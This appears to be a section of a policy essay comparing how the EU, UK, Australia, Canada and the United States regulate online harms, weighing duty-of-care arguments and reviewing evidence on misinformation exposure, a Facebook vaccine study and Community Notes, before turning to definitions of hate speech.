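Events in the summer of 2024 showed what the narrower British approach leaves out. On 29 July a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people were posting that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati. The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but by law they could release little else about the suspect. Riots followed in several towns, and many rioters attacked mosques and migrants.

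Much of the Act was not yet in force. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that full enforcement would have made "little difference" to the spread of the misleading content behind the violence. Explicit calls for violence and the stirring up of racial hatred would have counted as illegal content, but the false name would not, nor would much of the hostility to migrants, since immigration status is not a protected characteristic. The Act makes it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause more than trivial harm, but most people who passed on the name probably believed it. The police arrested one X user for this offence but never charged them, for lack of evidence.

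Baroness Jones, the minister responsible for online safety, disagreed with the committee and argued that the Act would have made a "material" difference because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. Ofcom told MPs that companies would have had to answer questions about their risk assessments and crisis plans. Representatives of Meta, TikTok and X could not say whether the Act would have changed what they did.

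The committee and the minister were partly talking about different posts. The Act covers calls to attack a hotel, but not most of the rumours that made people want to attack it. Nobody can say how much violence would have been prevented by removing the illegal posts faster. The committee's finding is convincing as a description of what the law covers, but more speculative as a prediction about the riots.

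A platform that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as complying with the Act, and misinformation is not one of the harms in the codes. The committee wanted companies to assess the risks of harmful lawful content and to reduce the reach of claims that fact-checkers had found false, without deleting them. The EU already has a similar power. In extraordinary circumstances, the Commission can require very large platforms to take special measures, which may include changing their algorithms.

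Neither law deals well with small sites. TikTok told the committee that much of the false and riot-related material on its service had started elsewhere. The heaviest British duties depend mainly on size, applying to services with recommender systems that have more than 34 million British users, or more than 7 million if people can reshare posts. Ofcom has a task force for small but risky sites, and the committee recommended a separate legal category for them. In the EU, a site popular only with a few hundred thousand extremists has no duty to assess systemic risks.

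### Australia, Canada and the United States

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 relies mainly on orders to remove particular material. It added serious abuse of an adult to the eSafety Commissioner's existing remit, which includes extreme material such as terrorist propaganda. The provision on adult abuse protects a particular person, so it often won't cover contempt for a whole group. Since December 2025, platforms have also had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The government introduced a bill on misinformation in 2024 but withdrew it that November because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

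Canada's proposed Online Harms Act, introduced in February 2024, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It listed seven kinds of content, including content that foments hatred and content that incites violent extremism or terrorism, but not misinformation. Wilfully promoting hatred against a group is still a crime for the speaker under Canada's Criminal Code.

In the United States, the First Amendment rules out much of what European regulators do. It protects expressions of hatred toward a group unless they amount to something like a true threat or incitement to imminent violence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

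Platforms also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. A state may not interfere with those choices just to produce a mix of opinions it prefers, which is a serious obstacle to any American law against echo chambers. But the majority did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, as one ranked purely by engagement nearly does.

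In 2022 California passed a law that grouped several of the harms much as European officials do. It required large platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that even these reporting requirements probably breached the First Amendment. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce them.

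American lawmakers have more freedom to regulate when they target a narrow class of content or a platform's design. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid complaint from the person shown. California and New York passed laws in 2024 to restrict what they call addictive feeds for minors, and companies have fought such rules in court.

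### How far the laws reach chatbots

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for services on which users see one another's posts, and the rules don't fit AI chatbots well. In the EU, a company that runs a very large platform must include any chatbot inside it when assessing the platform's risks. A separate chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. The Board has passed on findings that several chatbots invented or misreported information about candidates and voting rules. Ofcom said in 2024 that the British Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other, if it searches more than one website, or if it produces pornography. Ofcom later told the committee that the legal position of chatbots was not entirely clear, while the minister said that the Act did cover generative AI. In February 2026 the government promised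 to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and self-harm material. Since January 2026, California has required operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The newer rules mostly deal with children and self-harm, and contain little about misinformation or radicalisation.

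### The six harms compared

In the table, "named" means the harm appears in the law or its recitals, and "indirect" means a regulator can address it only through something else. The Canadian column describes the lapsed bill.

| Harm | EU | UK | Australia | Canada (2024 bill) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Disinformation named in recitals; otherwise indirect, through elections, health and security | Indirect: knowingly false and harmful messages, foreign interference | Absent | Absent | Absent; falsehood alone does not remove protection |
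| Hate speech | Named in recitals, if illegal | Named, if criminal or harmful to children | Indirect, mainly through abuse of individuals | Named | Absent; mostly protected speech |
| Echo chambers | Indirect: media pluralism, feeds without profiling | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Polarisation | Indirect at most, through civic discourse | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Digital addiction | Named in recitals; reached through well-being | Indirect, for children | Indirect, through the age limit | Indirect, through design duties for children | Named in some state laws, for minors |
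| Radicalisation | Indirect: terrorist content, public security | Indirect: terrorism offences | Indirect: terrorist material | Indirect: incitement to violent extremism | Absent from platform law; general criminal law applies |

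## Why regulators group them

European officials deal with false stories about vaccines and habitual late-night scrolling under the same article of one law, though the two have little in common. Most arguments for grouping such harms are administrative or political, and would hold even if the harms were unrelated.

### The same companies can act

The same company ranks false stories and hateful ones and decides whether the next video plays automatically, so its decisions can affect several of these harms. Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Online harm reduction*, argue that everything on a platform results from its owner's decisions about rules, software and spending on enforcement. They also treat harm to users and bystanders as a cost that the company imposes on other people, like a factory's waste, and say the company should pay to reduce it.

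In *Take care with that social media duty of care* (2018), the lawyer Graham Smith argues that making platforms responsible for what users say to each other puts the duty on the wrong party. He compares platforms to a railway, which is responsible for sparks from its engines but not for what passengers say to each other in the carriages. Harbinja and Leiser cite American research in which a small group of people typically accounts for most of the hate speech, the spread of misinformation and the consumption of radical content.

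Platforms promote some of what their users post, so a few people may write most of the abuse while the platform finds them most of their audience. In *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), its evidence to a parliamentary committee, Carnegie UK Trust recalls that Twitter promoted "Jews" in its list of trending topics while the musician Wiley was posting antisemitic tweets.

This reply works where a platform has spread the material, but it does little for grooming by private message or for a forum with 300 members. Woods and Perrin at first wanted to exempt services with fewer than a million British users, but dropped the threshold after others told them that terrible harm could occur in small networks. Dropping it was sensible, but it weakens the idea that a handful of companies can deal with everything. The fact that the same companies would be regulated is also a weak reason to treat these harms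 as one category, since the White Paper did not cover those companies' taxes or their purchases of rivals.

### New harms and slow laws

The UK government kept its 2019 list of online harms open because a fixed one might prevent quick action against a harm nobody had foreseen. Platforms change their software constantly, in Facebook's case often more than once a day, and Parliament is slower. The government proposed Ofcom in December 2000, and the regulator opened three years later.

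Evidence also comes slowly, because researchers can hardly run a long trial on a feature that keeps changing, least of all without the company's help. Woods and Perrin therefore rely on a version of the precautionary principle that British officials published in 2002. Under this version, authorities should act when they have good reason to think that something may harm health or the environment but know too little to assess the risk with confidence. The officials meant it as an alternative to prohibition, so that a business could keep operating while it managed the danger.

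The 2002 wording covers "human, animal or plant health" and the environment. That includes harm from videos about self-harm, and perhaps from compulsive use, but not from a bitter election campaign. Woods and Perrin broaden the wording when they apply it to social media, quoting it as harm to "human[s]" and leaving out "health".

Smith objects that precaution against speech stops people from saying lawful things before anyone has shown that what they say does damage, whereas precaution against pollution costs a factory money. In a later post, which the media-law blog Inforrm (2019) republished, he calls a regulator's flexibility and discretion vices where the rule of law is concerned, particularly when individual speech is at stake.

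Carnegie UK Trust answers that British media regulators have worked with loose definitions of harm for decades. The Communications Act 2003 required Ofcom to protect audiences from "offensive and harmful material" and left Ofcom to work out the detail. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, went to court over Ofcom's handling of Covid-19, but its challenge failed. This is a good answer to the claim that a regulator cannot define harm, but a weaker one to the concern that people need fair warning of the rules. Broadcasters have editors and lawyers who read the code, and people posting in a Facebook group do not. The UK Government dropped its own open-ended list of harms in December 2020.

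### A duty of care for platforms

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Under English common law, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them such a duty, breached it, and so caused damage that was not too remote. Claims rarely succeed when a third person did the harm, and courts are reluctant to compensate mental suffering that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Most claims over online abuse would fail for one or both of these reasons. Woods, a law professor, and Perrin, a former civil servant who helped to create Ofcom, wanted Parliament to close these gaps by statute.

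They started from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act mostly leaves employers to assess the risks and choose the precautions, such as how to guard each machine in a factory, and an inspectorate checks the results. An employer can refuse a precaution if the risk is insignificant and the cost is grossly out of proportion to it.

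Platforms would have a similar duty to keep users free from harm arising from the service. They would have a weaker duty to people who don't use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined.

Enforcement would run in a cycle. The regulator would consult on a template for measuring harm. Each company would measure the harm on its service, publish the figures with a plan for reducing them, carry out the plan and measure again. If the harm had not fallen, the company would have to produce a better plan, and the regulator could eventually fine it. Individuals could not sue for breach of the duty or take their own complaints to the regulator.

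Such a duty encourages regulators to group harms because it applies to whatever harm the system produces, and officials do not have to rule on individual posts. Eder (2024) makes a related case for the EU's law in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*. Users can appeal when a platform deletes a post, but these appeals do not reach many of the most important parts of a moderation system, and individual rights do not cover all of society's interests in it.

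The difficulty comes when the company has to measure harm. Woods and Perrin would have companies count things that the regulator's code treats as likely to be harmful, either kinds of post or features such as a recommender system, rather than measure the effect on each user. So the state avoids judging single posts partly by judging types of post in advance. Eder thinks civil society groups should develop such standards over time, rather than the European Commission, because guarantees of free expression bind the Commission directly. That would put some distance between the state and the decision, but such groups disagree about harmful speech at least as much as officials do, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

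### How far the workplace comparison goes

Woods and Perrin also compared platforms to bars and theme parks, and Smith reviewed the case law on such places. At a match in Reading, visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off the crumbling terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club was liable because it had done nothing after much the same thing happened less than four months earlier. In another case, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, since nobody had warning that the man would turn violent. Both cases concerned bodily injury, whereas the owner of a theme park has no duty to check what visitors say to each other.

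Woods and Perrin agree that existing law does not extend a duty built around injuries to cover words, which is why they wanted a new statute. Smith replies that this assumes the duty ought to be extended, which is the point in dispute. He is right that the analogy cannot prove it should be. But Parliament can create duties that the courts never would, so it is more useful to ask whether the method would work on the new harms.

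An injury at work has a date, a place and a medical record, so an inspector can count injuries before and after a factory fits a new guard. Everyone agrees that fewer is better. Threats and grooming are nearly as easy to count. Compulsive use is harder to measure, although researchers can ask users about lost sleep and failed attempts to stop. Companies can count false posts only if someone decides what is false, and the UK government said in the Online Harms White Paper that its regulator would not police truth.

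The method mostly fails for civic discourse. Surveys can measure how much voters dislike each other, but not how much of that dislike came from Facebook. There is also no agreed healthy level of political hostility. A platform might become quieter because people made peace, or because the angriest side drove the other off.

Woods and Perrin concede that harms to democracy differ from the rest of their list because they fall on society as a whole. They cite the Environmental Protection Act as a possible precedent. Pollution is a closer comparison than a factory accident, because a regulator can limit what goes into a river without finding the person it made ill. However, harm to democracy is harder to measure than mercury in water, and political parties are more likely to disagree about what counts as harm.

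The workplace model therefore suits some of the six harms much better than others. In the invented case of Martin, a platform could count the clips that told viewers to burn the migrants out and show that the number had fallen, but it could not similarly measure how much it had contributed to his loathing for people who vote differently.

### One regulator for conflicting aims

A measure against one harm can make another problem worse. A stricter automatic filter removes more hate speech, but also more posts that quote an insult to complain about it. If users are shown less political material, they may see fewer false stories but also miss some accurate local news. A regulator responsible for the whole field can weigh these effects against each other, while an official responsible only for hate speech has little reason to worry about people whose posts are removed by mistake.

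Grouping the harms under one regulator could also replace the patchwork that ministers had complained about. In 2019 the Information Commissioner dealt with personal data, the Electoral Commission with online campaigning, the Gambling Commission with betting sites and Ofcom with video on demand. Woods and Perrin considered five existing bodies for the new job, including the British Board of Film Classification and the Health and Safety Executive. They chose Ofcom, which had about 790 staff and 15 years' experience of digital issues.

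A single agency with wide discretion over speech could make the same mistake across everything it regulates. Woods and Perrin rely on the agency's independence from ministers and on human rights law to restrain it. That is a reasonable answer for Ofcom but less reassuring in the EU, where the Commission supervises the largest platforms and also proposes the laws and has political aims of its own.

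Putting these harms under one regulator helps less than it seems to, because Ofcom can weigh only the harms covered by its statute, and other regulators still handle data protection and competition. Companies that assess each risk separately may also miss conflicts between them. Nor does sharing a regulator show that the harms are related, since Ofcom also regulates postal services.

### Agreement without a shared diagnosis

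By March 2019 the duty of care had supporters with different concerns. The children's charity NSPCC wanted a version confined to children. The chief medical officers backed the idea in a commentary on screen time, and the Labour Party did so in a speech about distorted digital markets. They could all support a duty to prevent harm without agreeing on which harm mattered most.

Scholars of risk regulation call this kind of concept a boundary object. Groups with different aims can all use it, because each can interpret it in its own way while the others still recognise it. "Risk" is a boundary object in the Digital Services Act. Everyone can agree that platforms should reduce risks to minors, even if one politician is thinking of videos about extreme dieting, another wants to hide material about gay relationships, and a third wants to remove autoplay. Diplomats call deliberately loose wording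 constructive ambiguity, and the EU often finds it useful because its laws need the consent of many governments and parties.

This is a persuasive explanation of the grouping but a weaker justification for it. The explanation is an inference from the text and from how the EU usually negotiates, not from anything the drafters have admitted. Defenders of the grouping can say that if lawmakers waited for agreement on what healthy public debate looks like, the law would never pass, and that regulators, companies and researchers can settle the meaning with experience.

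But the disagreement has only moved somewhere less public. Companies write the first assessments and have a strong incentive to stress the risks that are cheapest to reduce. They can present a filter that keeps adverts away from unsavoury videos as a child-protection measure. Governments may not object, since they often prefer having posts removed to arguing about the design of the whole service. Vague wording would also attract just as many votes if the listed harms had nothing in common.

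### Borrowed urgency

Critics suspect that grouping the harms makes the unproven ones seem as urgent as the proven ones. In their foreword to the White Paper, ministers mentioned terrorist content, the undermining of civil discourse, and bullying in a single sentence. The evidence for the harms on their list was very uneven. In 2018 American companies made 113,948 reports of child sexual abuse material with a British connection, up from 82,109 the year before, but the government had no reliable count for designed addiction.

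Smith thinks the label "online safety" obscures which harms are really matters of safety. The Free Speech Union accepts that child abuse images and terrorist activity online merit new legislation, but would prefer simpler laws and more police funding. It considers "disinformation" too vague to regulate. *Online harm a risky duty of care*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, says the likely harm from "trolling" is hurt feelings.

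A duty of care on platforms would restrict lawful speech. Smith (2021), in *Online Safety Bill*, points out that neither book authors nor people who post online owe readers a duty of care for their safety. A platform would thus have to guard against words that the writer was free to publish. Smith also cites a Supreme Court case about a memoir of childhood abuse. A lower court had blocked the full text because it might cause the author's child psychiatric harm. The Supreme Court allowed publication, holding that no general law forbids people to publish distressing facts. A platform facing a fine might block such a text.

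Carnegie UK Trust replies that regulators penalise plenty of conduct that is not criminal, including harmful advertising. Woods and Perrin also argue that precaution is a defence against panic, because politicians have less excuse to ban kinds of speech or particular speakers when a company manages its risks early.

The criticism that grouping harms with terrorism makes them seem more urgent applies more to the White Paper than to the British law that followed. Parliament left out polarisation, echo chambers and adults' compulsive use, even though they had been grouped with terrorism for four years. The danger to lawful speech was real enough that ministers dropped the duties that caused most of the alarm. The EU kept the broad headings, and their effect depends largely on what the Commission asks companies to do under the vaguest of them.

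### The argument that needs evidence

Unlike the previous arguments, one further argument requires the six harms to have the same origin. It holds that platforms earn money from attention and so rank posts by predicted engagement, and that this ranking favours false, hateful, divisive and habit-forming material alike. Woods and Perrin come close to this argument when they quote Sean Parker, a co-founder of Facebook, who said in 2017 that the people who built such services wanted as much of users' time and attention as possible.

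Parker described a motive, which does not establish what the products did. If the argument is right, changing how platforms rank posts or earn money should reduce several of the harms together, and a single category would reflect how they arise. If hate speech fell after such a change but polarisation did not, or if compulsive use had little to do with ranking, regulators would need separate remedies even if they kept the single category.

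## Misinformation

Researchers testing whether engagement ranking favours falsehood first have to decide which posts to count, and they often disagree. The British government uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread by accident, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) explains in *The role of AI in addressing misinformation on social media platforms*. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), counts anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading" and ignores motive because it is so hard to prove.

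### Hard cases

After the Southport murders, a false name for the killer spread online. The person who invented it and someone who believed it and passed it on could have posted the same words, so a moderator who saw only the post could not tell disinformation from an honest mistake. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, accept that outsiders usually can't verify intent directly and suggest looking for indirect signs, such as fake accounts and coordinated posting. In Science's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), Kate Starbird, who studies election misinformation, calls disinformation a strategy rather than a piece of content, because a campaign can mislead people by promoting a selection of mostly true stories.

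Satire is untrue, but its author expects readers to notice. Malkamäki and colleagues therefore ask whether a post discloses what it is. This test works unless somebody shares a screenshot without the satirical site's name. It is also little help to moderation software, which CDEI says is poor at recognising satire.

Scientific consensus can change. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities did not accept that the virus spread through the air, but later they did. A committee of the US National Academies at first defined misinformation about science as information that contradicts the scientific consensus. Under that definition, early claims that the virus was airborne would have counted as misinformation even though they were correct. The committee has since changed its definition. The word "demonstrably" in the psychologists' definition handles such cases better, because a claim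 that nobody can yet show to be false is not misinformation, though it may become so if evidence later shows that it is false.

True stories that mislead are the hardest to classify. In January 2021 a Florida newspaper reported that a doctor had died about two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. The Chicago Tribune republished the article under a headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died after the vaccine and that officials were investigating. The article made clear that the authorities had found no link, but many Facebook users would have seen only the headline. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the case as a good example of misinformation, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Science that he doesn't find it useful to call it that. In a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation experts, more than half were inclined to count clickbait headlines as misinformation.

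Nyhan's reluctance makes sense if labelling a story misinformation is a reason to remove it, since a newspaper should be able to report that officials are investigating a death. But a legitimate story can still put people off a vaccine, and researchers can measure that effect without deciding whether to call the story misinformation.

### The vaccine study

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, compared stories like the Tribune's with the false ones that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged. Their method rests on a simple product:

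total effect = number of views × average effect of one view.

Researchers ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how reading various items changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the estimates to 13,206 links about vaccines on Facebook, then accounted for how many people had seen each one.

Flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. More than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's American users, saw the Tribune story. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report by the research centre CIDRAP. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that, overall, unflagged content that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the effect of the flagged falsehoods.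 If a flagged falsehood were three times as persuasive per view (a figure invented for illustration), the unflagged content would have needed 138 times as many views to have 46 times the effect.

The researchers also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. This figure is much less certain than the ranking of the two kinds of content. The researchers had to assume that a story glimpsed in a feed has the same effect as one shown in an experiment, and that changes in intention lead to changes in behaviour at the usual rate. Some readers would also have heard about the doctor elsewhere.

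Fact-checking may still have been useful despite the ratio of 46. Flagged stories had few views partly because Facebook limited their spread, so their total effect might have been much larger without the fact-checkers.

### How much people see

Most people see little fabricated news. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that fake news sites make up about 0.1% of what Americans consume across television and the internet. Untrustworthy sites, a broader group, received 5.9% of visits to news sites around the 2016 American election. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

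Large figures can mislead when they are reported without the overall volume of content. Newspapers widely quoted the figure that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 US presidential election, but the posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a small minority sees most of the material. Budak and colleagues collect several measurements from the United States:

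| Material | Minority | Its share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Posts by Russian influence accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |
| Visits to untrustworthy websites, 2016 campaign | The 20% with the most conservative news diets | 62% |

Age matters as well as politics. People over 65 see and share more false stories than younger adults do, although they are better at telling true headlines from false ones. Van der Linden and colleagues say nobody has explained this yet, but suggest weak digital skills and greater trust in news may contribute.

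Most of these studies identify misinformation by its source, using lists of unreliable websites. This method overcounts misinformation because such sites also publish true articles. It also does not count the Tribune story, and the vaccine study suggests that stories of this kind can have the largest effect.

Lists of the most shared stories make misinformation look worse than it is, because what people share differs from what they read. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

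### From belief to behaviour

Van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes, such as trust in institutions, and small effects on intentions. In one randomised trial, slightly fewer people in Britain and the United States said they would "definitely" get vaccinated after reading five social media posts containing misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines.

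Repetition makes a claim seem truer, even to people who know it is false, and the first few exposures have the largest effect. A person who rarely sees misinformation could therefore still be affected by a claim they see several times. But Budak and colleagues note that effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are less likely to build up in people who see misinformation only occasionally.

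There is much less evidence on how misinformation affects behaviour. Of the 759 misinformation studies in one review, fewer than 1% examined what participants later did. One reason is that researchers can't ethically give people false medical advice to see who follows it.

A rumour that drinking alcohol protected against Covid-19 probably killed some people in Iran, but far fewer than headlines implied. By May 2020 methanol had poisoned almost 6,000 people there and killed about 800. News reports blamed the rumour, and the World Health Organization cited the deaths as a clear case of harm from misinformation. But Iran bans ordinary alcohol, bootleggers often use methanol, and such poisonings are common. Later research suggested that most victims had been drinking for pleasure or escape.

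Better evidence comes from chance differences in people's exposure to misinformation. In the United States, a cable channel's number varies from place to place, which affects how many people watch it. Researchers used this variation to show that unreliable television news reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In Italy, a quasi-experimental study found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine lowered childhood vaccination rates. Both studies are good evidence that misinformation can change behaviour, but neither isolated the effect of how platforms rank content.

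The political scientist Thomas Wood has found that correcting false beliefs works quite well but generally doesn't change how people vote or whether they get vaccinated. The beliefs may not have been driving the behaviour, or the corrections may have come after people had made up their minds.

Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. Millions of Americans came across "Pizzagate", a false story that Democrats were holding children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a semiautomatic rifle and fired three shots. A survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly have missed him.

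### Overstated or understated?

Budak and colleagues think that public debate exaggerates how much misinformation people see, how far algorithms are to blame and how much it causes broader social problems. They expect most of the harm to occur among the few people who consume a great deal of false and extreme material, and they want platforms held accountable for it.

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation is far from rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Three of them had set out much of the reasoning earlier in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024).

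Much of the disagreement comes from how misinformation is defined. Budak and colleagues rely mainly on studies that count untrustworthy sites. Tay and colleagues include slanted selections of true facts, and narratives that start on obscure sites and reach people through respectable news organisations. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), van der Linden, one of Ecker's co-authors, complains that anyone can make the problem seem to disappear by counting only beliefs as absurd as the flat earth.

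They also ask different questions about cause. Budak and colleagues ask whether, for example, the anti-vaccine movement is larger than it would have been without social media. They doubt that it is, or at least that anyone has shown it, since opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines. Tay and colleagues ask what would change if all misinformation disappeared, and find it implausible that nothing else would. They accept that distrust of institutions makes people receptive to falsehoods, but compare it to the oxygen in a fire that somebody started with a match, where both the oxygen and the match are causes but the person who lit the match is still responsible.

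The vaccine study supports Ecker on the definition, at least for vaccines in early 2021, because a measure that misses the most influential stories is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Duncan Watts co-wrote both that study and the paper by Budak and colleagues, so the two camps overlap. Budak and colleagues have the better argument on platforms. Tay's thought experiment removes all misinformation from the world, including from newspapers, television and politicians' speeches, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from Facebook. Tay's example, the fraudulent research on the MMR vaccine, gained its influence through prominent media coverage.

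### Fact-checks and community notes

Professional fact-checkers' labels make people less likely to believe a false post and less willing to share it. But checking a claim can take days, and many people distrust fact-checkers. In one survey, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought they were biased. Software is faster but makes more mistakes. When YouTube relied on it more heavily early in the pandemic, removals doubled, and the company granted more than half of users' appeals, compared with about a quarter normally.

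X has ordinary users check posts through its Community Notes system. Contributors propose short corrections, called notes, and others rate how helpful they are. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and displays a note only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Meta has introduced a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note. The study compared each post that received a note with a mix of posts that didn't, weighted to match its history before the note. After a note appeared, further reposts fell by 46.1%, but reposts over the post's whole life fell by only 11.6% because most of the sharing had already happened.

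Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method and a longer period and found much the same pattern. Notes reduced reposts by 61.2% after they appeared, but by only 14.9% overall. A typical noted post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. They calculate that displaying notes two hours after posting would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

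Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, according to *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026). Contributors tend to flag the other side's posts and favour notes written by their own side. Requiring agreement between the two sides therefore keeps out biased notes, but it also blocks accurate ones on divisive subjects.

Notes do not seem to improve how people post after receiving them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, or an equivalent date for accounts without one. On average, the corrected accounts posted as much as before, and their posts were no less misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more after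 their first correction. A system that slows the spread of individual posts therefore has to keep doing so, often for the same people, because 36% of the corrected accounts received 76% of the corrections.

### AI-generated falsehoods

Evidence on AI-generated misinformation is still limited. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), which tracks AI-generated images and video, points out that most research on Community Notes has dealt with text. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced sharing more when posts contained images or video, and when the note's writer suspected altered media. But Chuai and Pilarski's team found that notes worked less well on posts with media. The results may differ partly because Slaughter's team measured the number of reposts prevented, which can be high simply because a post is popular.

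AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, but fake videos that nobody watches have no effect. Under the formula from the vaccine study, the total effect of misinformation rises if AI-generated material gets more views than the falsehoods it replaces, or if each view is more convincing. A count of fake images online doesn't measure how many people see them or how convincing they are.

AI also changes who is responsible. When a platform's own chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the company has produced the falsehood itself and can't say it only hosted what a user wrote.

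### Hosting or causing

Platforms host misinformation, but the claim that they cause the resulting harm requires evidence that people would see or believe less misinformation if the platforms worked differently.

The case that ranking algorithms increase exposure to misinformation is weak. People who consume a lot of false material often go looking for it. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its audience moved to similar sites and consumed as much fringe content as before. In the feed experiments during the 2020 American election, the ranked feed showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, although Meta had made other changes to its algorithm at the time. However, van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that platforms tend to promote emotionally negative content, which includes most misinformation. A study of Twitter also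 found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones, but that may reflect what users chose to share more than how the platform ranked posts.

The case is stronger for reach. The Tribune headline gave an impression that the article corrected, but Facebook showed the headline separately from the article, to more than 50 million people. The newspaper wrote the headline, and nobody has tested how far it would have spread under another design. Still, a feed that presents news as a stream of headlines makes this kind of error more likely, whoever writes them.

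Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, where platforms put the most effort into moderation. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, only 13% of them on material from outside the United States. As of 2021 it was available in 110 languages but had reviewers for 70. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more misinformation and to be at greater risk from it, though few researchers have measured either.

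## Hate speech

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Lawyers, platforms and researchers disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a count of hateful posts means little unless the definition is given. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 14 countries, the rules of 14 platforms and the definitions in research datasets. Only 16% of the dataset papers were in line with national laws, and 8% with the rules of the platforms that the posts came from.

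### Three working definitions

The legal definition is the narrowest. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The speaker must be urging an audience towards one of these, so contempt alone is not enough. A 2008 EU decision likewise requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against racial, ethnic and religious groups. The United Nations also uses a much wider working definition that includes any pejorative language about people because of who they are, but this definition is not legally binding.

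Platforms usually prohibit attacks on people for a protected characteristic, whether or not the post calls for action. Their lists of protected characteristics tend to be longer than those in law. In 2022 the policy of Twitter, now X, also covered caste, disability, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Researchers need a label they can apply to thousands of posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy. Other researchers use software such as Google's Perspective, which gives a post a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1. The score roughly predicts the share of readers who would find the post rude or disrespectful, which is not the same as finding it hateful.

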